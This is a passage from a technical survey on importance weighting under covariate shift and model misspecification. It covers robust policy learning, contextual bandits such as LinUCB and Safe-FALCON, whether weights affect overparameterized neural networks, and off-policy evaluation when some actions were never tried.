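The threshold works because $\bar f$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If another function differs from $\bar f$ by at least $2\varepsilon$ in some context, it must be at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth, so $\bar f$ is at least as accurate there. With enough data, $\bar f$ therefore cannot appear much worse than the other function when the two are compared. Where a function differs from $\bar f$ by less than the threshold, its error is small enough to ignore.

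With $\tau=3\varepsilon$, the method's target error is at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions in the class. The lasting part of the error no longer depends on $C$. The second part does, so rare contexts still slow learning, but it vanishes as data accumulate. The share of training contexts in which the prediction is off by more than $4\varepsilon$ also shrinks towards zero. Least squares cannot promise this. In the example, its error stays above $4\varepsilon=0.4$ in 5% of contexts however many records it has.

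With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constant of 17 makes the bound 0.17, barely below the 0.2 that least squares can reach. A variant with $\tau=2\varepsilon$ lowers the constant to 10 and the bound to 0.10, but its second term shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The advantage over least squares is clearer for larger shifts and better models. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, least squares can reach 0.25, while the bound with constant 17 is about 0.04.

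The assumption about the model is more restrictive, because the model class must contain a function that is close to the truth in every context, including the rare ones. If some function is close only on average over the training data, no method that must choose from the class can avoid amplification, since the class might contain only that function, which fails in the rare contexts. In the earlier two-group example, where treatment changes the outcome by −1 in group A and +2 in group B, the single effect with the smallest worst-case error is +0.5. It is off by 1.5 in both groups, so the bound is 17 times the square of 1.5, or about 38, which is too large to be useful. Disagreement-based regression therefore suits models that are slightly wrong everywhere, but not models that omit the main difference between groups.

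The proof also assumes a finite class of functions and bounded outcomes. The analyst does not need to know $C$, and an extension chooses $\tau$ from the data when $\varepsilon$ is unknown. But records enter and leave the comparison abruptly as a function's parameters change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues doubt that an analyst could minimise it efficiently. They report no experiments and leave open how often amplification does serious harm in practice.

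The method also applies to reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a series of decisions that each affect the next situation. The target population is then unknown because it depends on the policy the analyst has yet to choose. An existing algorithm that learns from old records has a lasting loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later reward. Adding the disagreement filter reduces this to order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, an improvement by a factor of about 4.5 when $C=20$. The result requires past data to cover every situation that any candidate policy could reach. Under a weaker, common measure of coverage, earlier lower bounds show that amplification is unavoidable.

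### Preparing for the worst population

Distributionally robust policy learning applies a similar caution to the policy itself. The analyst specifies a set of populations the policy might face and looks for the policy whose worst-case value across them is highest. Mo, Qi and Liu proposed this for individual treatment rules in 2020. In *Factored DRO* (2022), Mu, Chandak and colleagues develop a version that treats changes in the contexts separately from changes in the rewards. Like Kallus, they note that a change in contexts is a problem when the model cannot represent the best action for each context.

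Let $v_\pi(x)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in context $x$, and let the set contain every population within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta$ of the training population. Finding the worst of these looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number:

$$\min_{P:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{train}})\le\delta}\mathbb E_P[v_\pi(X)]=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[e^{-v_\pi(X)/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

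The worst population weights each context in proportion to $e^{-v_\pi(x)/\alpha}$, so contexts where the policy earns little reward become more common. These importance weights are based on where the policy performs poorly rather than on data about the target.

The rewards in one simulation by Mu and colleagues show the effect. Each person is one of two types, and 20% of the people in the training data are type 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy must give everyone the same action. The last two columns show each action's average reward in the training mix and in the reverse mix, which is 80% type 1.

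| Action | Type 1 | Type 2 | 20% type 1 | 80% type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

An ordinary method chooses action 3, but action 3 has a lower value than action 1 once type 1 makes up more than half of the population. A half-and-half mix has a divergence of about 0.22 from the training mix, so a robust method with a larger $\delta$ chooses action 1. Action 1 yields 0.09 less per person than action 3 if the mix stays as it was in training, and 0.09 more if the mix reverses.

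Critics object that such policies are too cautious, and the numbers lend weight to this objection. The robust choice is better only if the shift is likely enough or failing in the worst population is especially harmful. An analyst who knew that the mix would reverse would choose action 2 and earn 0.44. Mu and colleagues accept that too large a set can lead to needlessly poor performance. They suggest choosing its size from shifts seen in similar datasets, or calculating the worst population and asking an expert whether it is plausible. They also found that many settings performed about equally well.

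Treating changes in contexts and changes in rewards separately removes another source of excess caution. An earlier method by Si and colleagues considers the worst joint distribution of contexts and rewards. If rewards are only 0 or 1, that distribution can make failures more common in every context, which leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. The analyst then gets the ordinary policy back, having guarded against a general rise in failures rather than a change in contexts. With separate limits, the analyst can allow for a large change in the contexts and only a small one in how well each action works.

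Mu and colleagues compared their method with this joint version, an ordinary propensity-weighted method and one that penalises noisy estimates. They used the simulation, a scene-classification dataset in which one group's share rose from 30% to 85% between training and testing, and a voter-turnout experiment in which they trained the policy on one city and tested it on others. Their method did best under the shifted conditions in all three, but in the simulation it did slightly worse than the ordinary policy when the population barely changed. The researchers chose the voting cities for their large differences, so the tests measure what robustness can gain under a big shift but not how often such shifts occur.

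A policy that maximises the worst-case value can also continue to neglect a rare group. In the two-group example, suppose again that the policy must treat everybody or nobody. Every set of populations includes the training population, in which treating everybody earns −0.7. Treating nobody earns 0 in every population, so the robust policy treats nobody, however large the set, and group B gets no benefit. This method guards against harm but ignores missed benefits, which minimising the worst-case regret would take into account. Treating each person with probability two thirds gives both groups an expected regret of 2/3, whereas treating nobody gives B a regret of 2 and treating everybody gives A a regret of 1.

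A divergence of this kind is infinite for any population with contexts that never occur in training, so no choice of $\delta$ prepares a policy for those contexts.

### How exploiting a good policy can spoil it

A learner that collects its own data can also keep trying actions that its model predicts will have low rewards. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Sanath Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) shows why this matters with an example. The context is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm 1's average reward is 1 if the context is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2's reward is always 0.5. The learner wrongly assumes that each arm's average reward is a linear function of the context.

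At first, the wrong model produces a perfect policy, even though its estimates of arm 1's reward are wrong almost everywhere. When fitted to evenly spread data, the line for arm 1 is $-0.25+1.5x$, which crosses 0.5 exactly where the best action changes.

Once the learner follows that policy, it tries arm 1 only in contexts above 0.5, where the reward is always about 1. As these records accumulate, the fitted line for arm 1 flattens towards a constant 1, and the learner begins to choose arm 1 in every context. Always choosing arm 1 earns 0.5 per round, compared with 0.75 for the best policy.

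Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran LinUCB, the confidence-bound algorithm described earlier, on this problem. Its regret per round fell for the first few hundred observations and then rose again. Its confidence intervals don't protect against this because they account only for noise and assume that the line is correct. They also constructed problems in which the best line is almost exact on average, yet data from the best policy make LinUCB's intervals narrow around a bad line.

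A second algorithm, FALCON+, fails differently on the same problem, alternating between good and bad policies. It works in epochs that double in length and fits its model only to the previous epoch's data. An epoch with a good policy produces skewed data, so the next fitted line is bad and the learner uses arm 1 nearly everywhere. That epoch produces evenly spread data on arm 1, so the next line is good again.

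### Bandits that allow for a wrong model

The first remedy from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, called Epsilon-FALCON, sets aside a fraction $\epsilon$ of each epoch for choosing arms at random. In the rest of the epoch, the learner favours the arm $\hat a$ with the highest prediction and takes each other arm with probability

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat f(x,\hat a)-\hat f(x,a)\big)},$$

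where $K$ is the number of arms and $\gamma$ grows over time. With two arms, $\gamma=100$ and predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the learner takes the second arm about 2.4% of the time.

After each epoch, the learner refits its model to the data from this second phase, but considers only models that fit the random data almost as well as the best one. In the step-function example, this constraint excludes a flat line at 1, which fits the skewed data perfectly but is off by 1 in half of the contexts in the random data.

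For models with $d$ parameters, the total regret over $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\sqrt{KTd\,\ln(\ln T/\delta)}+KT\sqrt{b/\sqrt{\epsilon}}+\epsilon T.$$

The first term is the usual loss from learning, which becomes negligible per round. The middle term is the loss from misspecification, and it grows with every round. Here $b$ is the mean squared gap between the truth and the best model in the class when arms are chosen at random. The last term is the loss from the random choices. More exploration shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last. The best balance sets $\epsilon$ in proportion to $K^{4/5}b^{2/5}$, which requires a rough idea of how wrong the model is.

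A second paper by Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, removes that requirement. Its algorithm, Safe-FALCON, starts like FALCON+ and monitors its total reward, as the later algorithm by Carranza and colleagues does. If the total drops below what a correct model would almost certainly have earned, Safe-FALCON stops updating and permanently returns to the earlier policy with the best proven reward. Misspecification then causes a loss of order $\sqrt{KB}$ per round, where $B$ is the model's mean squared error under the least favourable way of choosing arms. The paper also constructs problems in which any policy built from the same models must lose that much, so no method of this type can improve on the rate.

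These worst-case guarantees can be loose. In the step-function example, $b$ is about 0.03 and $B$ is about 0.06. Leaving out the constants, the two bounds allow losses of roughly 0.44 and 0.35 per round, although always choosing arm 1 loses only 0.25 and the best line loses nothing. As in Qian and Murphy's example, a model's squared error poorly predicts the quality of its decisions here.

Safe-FALCON's simulation results are more encouraging than its bound. On the same step function, the algorithm detected the problem after several thousand rounds, and its regret then stayed level instead of rising. But it also stopped learning, so each run kept the policy it had returned to, even if that policy was mediocre. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest continuing to experiment after that point as a way to improve the algorithm.

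Both algorithms assume that all contexts come from one fixed distribution. Exploration gives the learner data on neglected actions, but only for the people who turn up.

### Unstable policies and the estimates they leave behind

Experimenters often want a bandit to support later analysis as well as make good decisions. After a health trial, for example, they may want to estimate how much a treatment helped and know how certain that estimate is. Guo and Xu show that a wrong model can undermine both the policy and the analysis.

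In their example, the context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Arm 0 pays 1/2 on average in both contexts and arm 1 pays 1/12, so arm 0 is always better. The learner's model is a line through the origin, $\theta_a x$, which cannot represent a constant reward. If an arm's true reward is $y$ and a share $q$ of its records have context −4, the least-squares slope is

$$\theta=y\,\frac{1-5q}{1+15q}.$$

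The slope therefore depends on where the learner tried the arm, and where the learner tries the arm depends on the slope. Ignoring the small amount of random exploration, two opposite patterns keep themselves going:

| Pattern | Predicted rewards at −4 (arm 0, arm 1) | Predicted rewards at 1 (arm 0, arm 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 at −4, arm 1 at 1 | 0.50, −0.33 | −0.13, 0.08 |
| Arm 1 at −4, arm 0 at 1 | −2.00, 0.08 | 0.50, −0.02 |

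In each row, the predictions lead the learner to repeat the pattern that produced them. Both patterns give the worse arm to half of the contexts, losing about 0.21 per round. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, keeping every action's probability at 1% or more. The runs split into two groups with different slopes and policies, and chance events early in a run determined which group it ended up in. In other environments they designed to be difficult, the estimates under common algorithms such as LinUCB settled on several different limits or kept oscillating.

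Propensity weighting fixes part of this. The weighted estimate approaches the slope for evenly mixed contexts, whichever pattern the run followed. In the example, that slope is −0.088 for arm 0 and −0.015 for arm 1.

However, estimating a wrong model consistently does not correct it. At context 1, these slopes give predicted rewards of −0.088 for arm 0 and −0.015 for arm 1, so a policy based on them would still choose the worse arm. A learner that ignored the context and compared the two average rewards would choose arm 0 in every context. Guo and Xu note that experimenters often prefer such simple bandits in early trials, partly to avoid using a wrong reward model.

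Weighting also does not guarantee valid confidence intervals. The precision of a weighted estimate depends on how often the learner took the arm in each context. The learner almost always took arm 0 at −4 in one group of runs and hardly ever did in the other, so the two groups' estimates have the same centre but different spreads. The pooled estimates therefore do not follow the normal distribution on which standard intervals rely.

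In 2025, Guo and Xu required the probability of each action to converge in every context and never fall below a fixed minimum. Their 2026 revision allows the probability to shrink towards zero, provided that its inverse, suitably rescaled, converges. If the probability falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, the intervals remain valid in large samples, but the typical error shrinks like $T^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 10,000 rounds, the error is of order 1/10 instead of 1/100. Guo and Xu reported in the 2025 abstract that the method can outperform existing ones for evaluating policies. In the revision, they found lower variance in two of five environments and made no general claim about precision.

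Smoother action rules are more likely to converge. LinUCB switches abruptly when two estimates cross. Boltzmann exploration instead takes each arm with probability proportional to $e^{s_a/\gamma}$, where $s_a$ is the arm's predicted reward and $\gamma$ is now a temperature. Suppose the predictions for two arms change from 0.50 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.50. A rule that favors the higher prediction but takes each arm at least 1% of the time moves the first arm's probability from 99% to 1%. At a temperature of 1, Boltzmann exploration moves it from 50.2% to 49.8%. Guo and Xu prove that if the temperature is high enough and every action keeps a minimum probability, the estimates and the policy converge to a single limit even when the model is wrong.

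That limit need not be a good policy, and the smoothness reduces reward. With correct predictions of 1/2 and 1/12 and a temperature of 1, the learner chooses the better arm only 60% of the time. It would lose about 0.17 per round, not much less than the 0.21 lost by choosing at random. A lower temperature would increase the reward, but the proof might not cover it.

Guo and Xu tested the intervals on data modelled on HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial in which a phone app suggested physical activity up to five times a day. They drew contexts at random from the records of its 37 users and generated outcomes from a model fitted to the real outcomes. The learner was given a noisy measure of "dosage", a summary of how much treatment a person has recently received. The aim was to estimate how dosage changes the effect of a suggestion, since people may stop responding to frequent prompts.

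The researchers collected data with four rules: random choice, two forms of Boltzmann exploration, and a bandit that ignored the context and explored less over time. Over 2,000 simulated trials of 10,000 decisions each, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time under all four. In their other simulations, coverage was also close to 95% for the three rules with a fixed minimum probability. The rule that explored less over time sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow, and in one environment it gave intervals that were too wide.

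The HeartSteps test covers only rules that the theory predicts will be stable. LinUCB was not one of the four rules tested, so the test does not show how badly LinUCB's intervals would perform in such a trial. The simulation also drew each person's dosage independently of the learner's earlier choices. In a real trial, every suggestion the app sends raises the dosage at the next decision, so the policy affects later contexts as well as the recorded actions.

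## Whether weights change what large neural networks learn

Most of the models discussed so far are too simple to fit all their training data, so they must make errors, and weights influence where those errors fall. A large neural network can often fit every training example, including the few from rare contexts, which leaves no training errors for weights to redistribute. If weights make no difference to such a network, supporters of weighting lose their main tool. The case for unweighted fitting also seems stronger, because a model that fits all its training data appears well-specified.

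A model can fit every training example without being well-specified. For example, a network can reproduce the outcomes of ten school-leavers exactly and still predict badly for an eleventh. Much of the dispute is about whether weights become unnecessary because a model fits every example or because it is well-specified.

### Cats, dogs and a weight of 256

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, started the dispute with an experiment on image classifiers. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted errors on the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

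Early in training, the networks labelled more test images as dogs when dogs had the larger weight. The effect faded once the networks had separated the training images. By the end, the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relationship with the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which raises agreement, but even extreme weights still seem to have mattered little.

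Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect. Practitioners usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, so weights may still matter in ordinary use.

L2 regularization, which penalises large coefficients, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, preserved part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help. Removing images of one class clearly changed the predictions, and weights did not undo that change. Byrd and Lipton suggest discarding examples from the larger class as an alternative to weighting, but if a group makes up 1% of the records, balancing the data this way discards 98% of them.

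Weights arguably should not matter here, because a photograph of a cat is almost never a photograph of a dog. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the test after flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each class, so that a cat image had a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog". If dog labels count more than 19 times as much as cat labels, the rule with the lowest expected loss is then to call every image a dog, because the 5% of cat images labeled "dog" outweigh the 95% labeled "cat". But the networks fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights again had little effect, even though the best rule now depended on them.

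### Why the effect fades

A classifier with two training points shows how this happens. One point lies at $x=1$ and has a positive label, and the other lies at $x=-1$ and has a negative label. The classifier computes a score $\theta x+b$ and predicts the positive label when the score is above zero. Each point has a margin, which is its score with the sign reversed for the negative point:

$$m_+=\theta+b,\qquad m_-=\theta-b.$$

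Both predictions are right when both margins are positive. With weights $w_+$ and $w_-$, the logistic loss is

$$w_+\log(1+e^{-m_+})+w_-\log(1+e^{-m_-}).$$

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing both margins. After many steps, each margin is roughly the logarithm of its weight times the number of steps, plus a constant. A tenfold weight therefore adds about $\log 10\approx2.3$ to the positive point's margin. That lead stays the same while both margins grow without limit. The boundary between the two predictions lies at

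$$x=-\frac{m_+-m_-}{m_++m_-},$$

so it drifts towards zero, where it would be without weights. The table shows its position when the positive point has ten times the weight, both coefficients start at zero and the learning rate is 0.005.

| Training steps | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 |
| 100 | −0.66 |
| 10,000 | −0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.11 |

The classifier labels a new case at −0.15 positive after 10,000 steps and negative after a million, although it labels both training points correctly throughout.

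*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the positive weights. The gap between the learned boundary and the widest-margin one shrinks only like $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Weights affect the speed, and training can be faster if the heaviest weights go to the examples closest to the boundary. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final classifier.

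L2 regularization restores some of the weights' effect because it stops the margins from growing. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta^2+b^2)$ to the two-point example puts the boundary at −0.52 with $\lambda=1$, at −0.30 with $\lambda=0.1$ and at −0.15 with $\lambda=0.001$. The weight is ten in all three cases, so the strength of the correction depends on $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the target population. Byrd and Lipton raise this problem and leave open how to choose the penalty.

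### Changing the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. The logistic loss falls exponentially at large margins, so a fixed increase in the margin cancels any given weight. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, like $1/m^\alpha$, where $m$ is the margin. With $\alpha=1$, the ratio of the two margins in the example tends to the cube root of the ratio of the weights. A tenfold weight therefore keeps the boundary at about −0.37 however long training lasts.

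The cube root also suggests that ordinary importance weights may be too weak for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with far more features than records, trained on data in which one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other. They prove that weighting the rarer class by about $\tau^3$ can bring the error on balanced test data close to zero in settings where the widest-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8.

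They also trained neural networks until the networks fitted all the training data. One test used cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one, and the other used photographs of celebrities in which hair colour was correlated with sex. With weights, the new loss gave test accuracy as much as 9% higher than the usual loss. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 improved its results further. On cats and dogs, however, the best competing method was still about 2% more accurate after extensive tuning. The new loss makes weights effective again, but the analyst has to tune their strength.

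### Squared error and changing weights

Changing the tail of a classification loss does not help a model that predicts rewards by least squares. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers the least-squares case, which is closer to the outcome models in policy learning. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is the ordinary unweighted fit.

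Their argument starts with a linear model that has more features than records. Each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a combination of the records' feature vectors. Weights alter how much each record contributes, but the coefficients can only move in the directions those vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one set of coefficients reachable from the starting point fits every outcome, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero leads to that same set. In the two-point example, squared error always leads to the line $\theta=1$, $b=0$, because no other line passes through both points.

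Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks under some technical conditions. The extension allows the weights on training examples to change during training if they settle at positive values, so it can also cover robust methods that repeatedly give more weight to groups with high losses. For squared error, they prove that L2 regularization makes a substantial difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss ends below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

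The theory describes networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and it assumes that training continues until it converges. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but add that in benchmarks based on real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training even with early stopping.

### Flexible models that are still wrong

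Gogolashvili and colleagues object that most studies of flexible models under covariate shift considered well-specified cases, where weights are unnecessary. A flexible model can still be misspecified, for example if it can represent only smooth functions and the true function jumps. For kernel ridge regression with arbitrary weights, they bound the error by the sum of a term that shrinks as data accumulate and a fixed term, which is the distance between the projection those weights produce and the projection for the target population.

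This result is compatible with the findings of Zhai and colleagues because kernel ridge regression includes a penalty, so it need not fit every training outcome exactly. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that the second part disappears if the model class can approximate any function as closely as required. They accept that adding parameters can bring a misspecified model close to a well-specified one.

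Weights can therefore lose their effect for a harmless reason or a harmful one. In the two-group example, a model with a separate treatment effect for each group gives the same unbiased estimates with and without weights. In the test with flipped labels, the weights had no effect because the networks fitted mistakes in the data, even though the weighted loss implied a different rule. An analyst who finds that weights make no difference still has to work out which has happened, and perfect accuracy on the training data is not enough to tell.

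### Stopping early, changing weights and correcting an old model

The studies from 2026 mostly examine ways to use weights before they lose their effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and ten each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but began to tell the rare ones apart only at about step 183. With weights, it improved on all four at similar rates and distinguished them by about step 70.

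They explain the delay with a simplified network trained by squared error. The signal for separating the common classes is $\sqrt R$ times as strong as the signal for separating the rare ones, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples. The time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal, so with $R=10$ the rare distinction takes about 3.2 times as long. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the two times equal. The final model is the same with or without the weights, so the benefit depends on when training stops.

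Wang and colleagues used weighted accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, and early stopping improved results for both losses they tested. But weighted accuracy can be as noisy as weighted cross-validation if contexts common in the target population are rare in the validation data.

In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the weights throughout training. For each small batch, their method compares the network's losses or internal features on the training examples with those on a few labelled examples from the target population. It adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together, then updates the network. They tested it on ImageNet, a large image collection, after corrupting 40% of the training labels. Ordinary training reached 57.7% accuracy, while the four versions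 of the new method reached 63.3% to 65.9%.

In that test, the weights had to reduce the influence of wrong labels, which is a different task from correcting covariate shift. The method may also set some weights to zero, which removes those examples from the fit, whereas the theory of Zhai and colleagues requires every weight to settle above zero. The method also needs labels from the target population, and the designer of a policy often has none when the policy starts.

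Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, keep the existing model and add a correction fitted to weighted data. The weights make the training data match the target population on chosen features and on the model's own predictions, while staying as close to equal to one another as possible. They tested the method with boosted decision trees on 292 covariate shifts in tabular income, credit and health data.

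For the more harmful shifts, the weighted correction improved the original model's performance by an average of 24.5%, compared with 24.2% for the same correction without weights. For moderately harmful shifts, the figures were 10.7% and 9.3%. When the shift made the task easier, the unweighted correction did slightly better. Weighting mattered much more for a misspecified linear model. Under harmful shifts, the unweighted correction helped that model little or made its predictions worse, while the weighted correction improved them substantially. These results support Gogolashvili and colleagues' explanation, but the experiments did not include deep networks.

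### A decision policy trained with weights

All of these experiments test predictions. Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues instead used weights to train a policy, in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026; journal version 2024). The policy controls a power converter, a device that changes one voltage into another. It is a small neural network trained to imitate an existing controller, which chooses each action by simulating the consequences and therefore needs a lot of computation.

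In one study, researchers trained neural networks to imitate a converter's controller. They drew a million training situations evenly from the converter's whole operating range, recorded the controller's choice in each, and gave more weight to situations that resembled measurements from a real run. Weighting reduced the network's imitation error on those measurements by about a third, from 0.0385 to 0.0259, but increased it over the whole range by about 10%, from 0.152 to 0.168. When the networks ran the converter, weighting reduced the typical voltage error from 0.853 to 0.622, close to the original controller's 0.594.

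The weighted network did worse when the researchers disconnected the equipment the converter was powering, because such situations had received little weight. Networks trained only on the measurements could not keep the converter within its operating limits, so the evenly drawn examples were necessary even though most had small weights.

This shows that weights can improve a decision policy when the model is small. The network had ten hidden units and only 81 adjustable numbers, or parameters, so it could not have fitted all of its million examples. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues note that weights have a limited effect on overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit all their training data. The study also avoided a major difficulty of policy learning, which is that records of past decisions do not show the right action. The researchers could get it from the original controller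 for any situation.

### What would settle the question for policies

The same problem can arise when a designer trains a large network directly on records of past decisions. Suppose record $i$ has context $x_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$. With importance weights $w(x_i)$ and propensity scores $e(a_i\mid x_i)$, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\frac{r_i}{e(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

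If all the contexts differ and the network can assign any action probabilities in each one, it can maximise every term separately. The policy then repeats the recorded action wherever the reward was positive and avoids it wherever the reward was negative. Neither kind of weight changes this solution. This policy is likely to be poor, because a single noisy reward determines the choice in each context. A designer would have to regularise the network or stop training early, and both can give the weights some influence again.

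An informative experiment would compare weighted and unweighted training on policy networks of increasing size, from ones too small to fit all the training records to ones that can. The researchers would assign actions at random with known probabilities and make some contexts rarer in training than in the target population, without removing them. In a simulation, they would know the expected reward of every action, so they could measure regret separately in common and rare contexts. They would tune both methods equally and compare them on new contexts at several stopping times.

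If weighting stopped helping in larger networks because regret in rare contexts was already low without it, the result would favour fitting a better model. If the weights lost their effect while regret in those contexts stayed high, designers would need another loss, earlier stopping or more data from those contexts. The clearest support for weighting would be a lasting advantage for weighted training in the largest networks, with the stopping time chosen without access to the test results.

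## Whether weights can help where data are missing

An importance weight changes how much a record counts, so it has no effect where there are no records. If a course's first intake included ten school-leavers, a weight of 100 each gives them the influence of a thousand students, but the fit still uses only ten outcomes. If the intake included no school-leavers, weighting cannot add them to the fit. The designer then has to limit what the policy may do, rely on a model to extrapolate, or collect new data.

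### Actions that nobody tried

Sometimes the data include every context but lack an action in some of them. Suppose 70% of students on a ten-unit course are graduates and 30% are school-leavers. Past staff sent reminders to a random half of the graduates and to none of the school-leavers. Graduates finish 6 units on average with a reminder. School-leavers finish 5 on average without one. They would finish only 4 with one, but the staff cannot know this.

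Reminding everyone has a true value of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 units, and reminding only graduates has a true value of 5.7. But no school-leaver in the data got a reminder, so propensity weighting estimates the value of reminding everyone as 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which treats school-leavers as if they would finish no units.

The ranking of the two policies is still right, but only by luck. Suppose the staff instead score each student by the negative of the number of units left unfinished. This subtracts 10 from every reward and should not change the ranking.

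| Policy | True value (units finished) | Estimate | True value (minus units unfinished) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind everyone | 5.4 | 4.2 | −4.6 | −2.8 |
| Remind only graduates | 5.7 | 5.7 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

With the second scoring, the worse policy looks much better. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula. If $U(x)$ is the set of actions that nobody tried in context $x$, the bias of the propensity-weighted estimate is

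$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a\in U(X)}\pi(a\mid X)\,\mu(a\mid X)\Big].$$

The estimate counts the reward of every untried action as zero. This makes the policy look worse than it is if zero is the lowest possible reward, and better than it is if zero is the highest. Neither more data of the same kind nor a limit on the weights removes this error.

The doubly robust estimator does not avoid the problem either, because there are no observed rewards to correct the outcome model's prediction for an untried action. The model's full error in that prediction remains even if the propensities are right.

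### Restricting actions, extrapolating, or restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses. The most direct is to forbid any action that the old policy never took in the same context. This removes the bias, but the new policy can never choose the best action in a context where the old policy didn't try it, even if that action worked well in similar contexts. The designer also has to compute the old policy's probabilities for every new case and, after several rounds of updating, those of every earlier policy.

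A designer can also fill in the missing rewards. The cautious choice is to assume the lowest possible reward, which discourages untried actions without forbidding them. A more optimistic choice is to use a regression model's predictions, as the doubly robust estimator does automatically. The bias then depends on the model's errors for the untried actions, which cannot be measured from the records.

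The third response limits how often the new policy may choose untried actions. This seems to require a list of them, but Sachdeva and colleagues show that the recorded propensities are enough. On average,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{e(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

equals one minus the share of the policy's choices that fall on untried actions. For the policy of reminding everyone, the ratio is 2 for the graduates who got a reminder and 0 for all other students. The average is 0.7, so 30% of the policy's choices have no data behind them. In training, the limit amounts to adding a constant to every reward before weighting, which controls the choice of zero point that caused the trouble in the table.

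The researchers tested these methods on decision problems made from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset. They trained neural networks as policies and set the old policy's small probabilities to zero, until it never tried about 80% of the actions. Plain propensity weighting did worse as more actions went untried, and did very badly when the researchers shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Forbidding untried actions also performed poorly.

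The doubly robust method and the limit on policies both did well on both datasets. When the researchers weakened the regression model by hiding some of its inputs, the doubly robust method lost much of its advantage, but the limit on policies, which uses no such model, was unaffected. On the images, the limited policy's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of untried actions rose from 43% to 81%. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the policies, especially when the model may be wrong.

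These tests removed actions rather than contexts, and a network could often learn about a missing action from similar images. The limit also applies to the average over all contexts. If it allows 5% of choices to be untried actions, a policy could choose untried actions for everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population.

### Weights without an upper limit

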